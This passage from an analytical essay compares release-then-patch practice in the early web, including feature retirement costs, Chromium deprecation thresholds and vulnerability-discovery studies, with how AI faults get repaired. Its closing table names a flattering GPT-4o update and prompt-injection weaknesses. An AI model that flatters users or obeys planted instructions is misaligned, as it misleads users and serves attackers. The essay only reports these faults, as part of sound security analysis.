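| Sites that rely on the feature (*N*) | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost of changing each site (*c*) | $200 | $200 |
| Coordination (*K*) | $50,000 | $2 million |
| **Total cost of retirement** | **$260,000** | **$22.01 million** |
| Cost if no site relied on it (a patch) | $10,000 | $10,000 |

In five years the retirement has become about 85 times as expensive, while a patch would still cost the same. So no single ratio, such as the thirty to one that Bliss and colleagues cite for late corrections, can describe both.

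If the feature causes $1 million of harm a year, retiring it in year 1 pays for itself in about three months, but retiring it in year 6 takes 22 years to pay for itself. In year 6, site owners would pay $20 million and the browser maker would pay most of the rest, while users would suffer the harm if nobody acted.

The model helps explain why some retirements eventually succeeded. Google could block Java applets because *N* had fallen. When it changed Chrome's cookie default, most affected sites could restore the old behaviour by relabelling a few cookies, which kept *c* low. But in the model, every dependent has somebody who can make the change, whereas in practice a site with no maintainer breaks.

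### How rare a feature must be before Chrome drops it

Browser makers try to estimate *N* before they remove anything. Chromium's *Blink principles of web compatibility* (2017), a guide for engineers working on the part of Chrome that displays pages, gives rules of thumb for the share of page views that a change would affect:

- 0.1%, or one in 1,000, is large.
- 0.001%, or one in 100,000, is small but not trivial.
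- Less than about 0.00001%, or one in 10 million, is generally trivial.

These limits are so low because Chrome's users view about 771 billion pages a month. A change that seriously broke only 0.0001% of them would frustrate somebody about every three seconds. In 2014, Jägenstedt wrote in *Criteria for deprecation vs. removal* that Chromium's engineers normally began warning developers about a feature's removal only when its use was below about 0.03%.

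Usage alone can be misleading, because *c* varies a lot. Fewer than 0.006% of page views used a function for opening dialog boxes, but it had no good substitute, and Chromium's removal of it caused a great deal of trouble, especially inside companies. Another removal affected about 0.0000008% of use and still severely disrupted customers who ran Chrome on public kiosks. Yet a change that affected more than 0.01% mostly made small icons disappear.

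Chromium's engineers accept more breakage when a change improves security. They stopped pages from sending the whole browser window to a "data URL", an address that contains the page's content, because criminals were using such addresses to steal passwords and other details. About 0.05% of all navigations used them. Between April 2013 and March 2017, the engineers considered more than 200 breaking changes and approved some plan for about 85% of them. Removing features that few people use is therefore fairly routine, though engineers probably didn't propose the removals that were least likely to be approved.

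Competitors still influence which features Google removes from Chrome. According to Chrome for Developers' *Feature deprecation and removal in Chrome*, Google usually keeps a feature if other browser makers plan to continue supporting it.

Chromium's guide also says that engineers who release a feature before other browser makers agree on its design take on an obligation. They must be more willing to break pages later if the agreed design differs. Chromium followed this policy when it set out to remove an early method of building reusable page components that many sites already used. Netscape had no such policy for JavaScript.

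### Why companies release early

Ross Anderson argues that companies in these markets release early for good commercial reasons. A product becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. The first copy of a program is expensive to make, but further copies cost almost nothing. Customers who have invested in one product find it costly to switch. Together these conditions tend to produce one dominant company, so being early matters a great deal.

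Anderson sums up the resulting policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and calls it perfectly rational behaviour in many such markets. The companies also have to attract outside programmers, whose products make the companies' own more useful. Strict security makes those programmers' work harder, so a company may leave it out and let users deal with the consequences.

This fits the browser war well. It also means that urging one company to be more careful may achieve little, since a less careful competitor could take its place.

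### Whether finding flaws pays

Release-then-patch assumes that each flaw the good side fixes leaves fewer for attackers. Ross Anderson doubted that this would help much in a large program. He imagined one with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but there is only a 1% chance that the attacker's flaw is among them. (Anderson's text has 100,000 and 10%, apparently an arithmetical slip. The corrected figures strengthen his argument.)

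The defender does better if one change removes a whole class of flaws, or if the part of the program that matters for security is small enough to check completely.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper first presented in 2004, asked whether the search was doing any good in practice. Publishing a flaw helps attackers too, because many users take months to install the fix. If *p* is the chance that attackers would otherwise have found the flaw themselves, publishing it reduces the expected damage only if

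*p* × (*private damage* + *public damage*) > *public damage*

Private damage comes from attacks made before anyone else knows of the flaw, and public damage comes from attacks made after it is disclosed. If private damage is 20 and public damage is 100, both invented figures, publishing is worthwhile only if *p* is above 83%.

Rescorla estimated *p* from how quickly the number of undiscovered flaws was falling. He examined four operating systems in a public database, including Windows NT 4.0, which had 111 recorded flaws. None showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery. His most favourable estimate was that half of a program's flaws were found in about two and a half years, and he could not rule out that the number left was hardly falling. He concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort of looking for flaws, though he exempted research into new kinds of flaw.

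One critic replied that different people tend to find the same bugs, which would make *p* higher. Rescorla (2004) accepted on a mailing list that this was an open question.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), tested his conclusion with better data. Rescorla's database often failed to record when a flaw had first appeared. They traced each flaw through the old source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, and covered 15 versions over seven and a half years:

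- They found 140 flaws, of which 87 (62%) were already in the first version they studied.
- At least 61% of the code in the last version had not changed since the first.
- Half of the known original flaws took at least 2.6 years to come to light.
- Reports of original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

A statistical model that fitted the data suggested that people had found about two-thirds of the original flaws by the end. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how many people were looking, so the fall in discoveries might partly mean that fewer people were. This system was also the one most likely to improve with age.

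But a later paper by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, supports them. It extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox, with 1,630 flaws. Both programs became more secure overall. The improvement came from continued repair, since new code did not reliably contain fewer flaws than old code. Firefox had almost ten times as many flaws for its size as OpenBSD, but its developers removed them sooner. The median flaw lasted 308 days in Firefox and 477 in OpenBSD.

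Together, these studies are decent evidence that patching works, slowly, when one team controls the code. They count flaws that developers could remove from their own programs, so they are little reassurance about a behaviour like `==`, which developers understood but could not remove.

### What automatic updates changed

Rescorla's argument depended heavily on slow patching. For an earlier study, *Security Holes . . . Who Cares?* (2003), he repeatedly checked servers after the announcement of a flaw in OpenSSL. More than two-thirds were still vulnerable two weeks later.

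Browsers were not much more up to date. Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, reported that 45.2% of people visiting Google in mid-2008 were not using the latest version of their browser. Some users told the researchers that updates interrupted their work or changed things they liked. Updating Opera took about ten decisions, much like installing it.

Chrome, which Google released that year, removed those decisions. It checked for updates every five hours, installed them in the background and switched to them the next time the user opened the browser. Users could not turn this off. *New Browser Security Paper* (Frei, 2009) reported that 97% of Chrome users had the newest minor version 21 days after its release. Duebendorfer worked for Google, but the comparison used the version numbers that browsers sent to Google's servers, and the explanation is straightforward.

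Automatic updates made patches cheap for the company to distribute and almost effortless for the user to install. They also shortened the period in which attackers could exploit a published flaw, which strengthens the case for disclosure in Rescorla's formula.

Their effect on retirement was smaller. A company can now try a change on a few users and reverse it quickly, which lowers *K*. Site owners still have to change their pages and may now have less time to do it. According to Chromium, if one or two people report a problem during testing, engineers should expect about 100 times as much trouble when everybody gets the change.

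### Objections to the web's record

Flaws that lasted for decades are easier to remember than flaws that Netscape fixed before the next beta, so a history of famous cases makes release-then-patch look worse than it was. The Firefox study helps correct this, because patches were almost always available by the time the 1,630 flaws it covered became public. If every flaw counts equally, patching succeeded far more often than it failed.

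But some flaws are more harmful than others, and a few that last for years can do more harm than many quick repairs prevent. The selection problem rules out using these cases to estimate how often early release goes wrong, but it casts much less doubt on the explanation of why some repairs took so long.

Another objection is that greater care would have delayed a very useful technology. Steve Crocker, who worked on the internet's predecessor, told SC Magazine (2019) that its designers had traded security for speed. He thought a focus on security would have slowed the internet's growth in the 1990s. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, doubted that people would have adopted a network with encryption built in from the start, because it would have been too hard to use. Both were defending their own work and talking about the internet of the 1970s, when encryption equipment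 was expensive, whereas by 1994 Netscape could put encryption in a free browser.

The objection is stronger when it concerns competition. If Netscape had waited a year, Microsoft might have set the rules for web pages, and its record with Windows components in Internet Explorer suggests that its rules would have been no safer. Ross Anderson's argument makes this quite likely. Delay by one company could have deprived the public of a year of benefits and left it with worse flaws.

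Many of the best opportunities did not require such a delay, though. Netscape turned down an outside review of its encryption, and both browser makers could have refused third-party cookies by changing a default. Accepting the review or changing the default would have taken some time or money, but hardly a year. Completely redesigning Java's protections was a much larger job, and the objection is a serious one in that case.

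Haste also didn't cause every flaw in the table. US law required the export-grade keys, and cross-site scripting exploits the mixing of text and instructions in web pages, which predates Netscape. If Netscape had moved more slowly, it would probably have avoided the guessable seed and the worst faults of SSL 2.0, but it would still have needed a way to retire whatever its engineers missed.

### Where AI is easier to repair, and where it is harder

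The AI cases give mixed answers to the same four questions.

| Fault | Publicly known | Remedy available | Unsafe behaviour gone, or off by default | Who had to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | April 2025, within days | At once (the previous version) | Late April 2025 | OpenAI |
| Prompt injection | September 2022 | Partial defences only | Still there | Model developers and makers of connected products |
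| MCP's lack of standard access control | November 2024 | March 2025 | Still optional | The programmers of each server |
| DeepSeek R1-0528's weakness against planted instructions | September 2025 | Newer models | Never, in existing copies | Everyone who has a copy |

AI companies have an advantage over the web of 1995 because they host their models centrally and can retire an old one without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when 0.1% of users chose it each day. Chromium's developers would consider a feature with that share of page views heavily used. Users and page views are different measures, but the comparison suggests that an AI company can retire a product at a level of use that would make browser engineers hesitate.

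Trained behaviour is also harder to repair because nobody can describe it as exactly as web code. Eich could say exactly which comparisons his new `==` would change, and Chromium's engineers can add a counter to a feature to learn how often pages use it. Retraining a language model to remove one habit, by contrast, may change others. OpenAI could count GPT-4o's users, but not how many of them relied on its warmth, its way of following instructions or its particular mistakes. A developer may therefore not know until people complain whether a change has only fixed a flaw or has also removed something they relied on.

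Products add to this dependence. A company that has tested its software against one model may have to test it again when the model changes, so *N* × *c* can grow even though the developer owns the model. Shared rules such as MCP are even more like the web, because many independent owners build on them.

The web's record is least helpful for flaws that nobody knows how to fix. Engineers knew how to escape text and replace SSL 2.0, and then waited for others to act. Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, and more time in public use doesn't guarantee one.

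The cost model also leaves out harm before the repair. If a fault does *h* damage a day and lasts *t* days, early release adds *h* × *t* of damage to the cost of the repair. Hosting can make *t* very short, but a popular model can do a lot of damage in a day. As Bliss and colleagues point out, some harms cannot be undone. No repair will bring back a person who has died or recover a private document that has spread. A short *t* is therefore a good defence of early release only when the worst likely harm is tolerable.

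### Whether AI will make old flaws cheaper to remove

AI can now do much of the work of finding and repairing flaws. It can also help programmers write computer-checked proofs that a program has a particular security property. A valid proof rules out a kind of failure for every input it covers, while bugs may remain even when testing finds none.

Ross Anderson's arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI gives both sides 1,000 times as much testing, but the defender goes first and fixes everything it finds. After the defender's 10 billion hours of testing, about 45 of the million flaws remain. The attacker, now with a million hours, has less than a 5% chance of finding one of them. If the attacker goes first, it finds about 1,000 flaws in the same million hours. AI testing therefore helps defenders most if they can use it before release, or at least before attackers do.

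AI could help with retirement mainly by lowering *c*, the cost per site. It could find the pages that rely on an old behaviour, rewrite them and test the result. If it cut *c* from $200 to $10 in the invented example, the cost of retirement in year 6 would fall from $22.01 million to $3.01 million, and coordination would make up two-thirds of the total. Owners would still have to let an AI system change their sites, and a site without an owner would still break.

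Proving that software meets its specification also doesn't fix a bad specification. A flawless implementation of SSL 2.0 would still have left the handshake unprotected, because the protocol included no protection for it. A browser that sends third-party cookies works as its makers intended, and advertisers and privacy regulators would disagree about those cookies even if the programming cost nothing.

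Faster discovery of flaws could even make systems that are slow to change less secure. By Rescorla's reasoning, a newly published flaw is most dangerous while many machines remain unpatched. If AI finds flaws in old protocols faster than owners can retire those protocols, attackers will have more known flaws to exploit.
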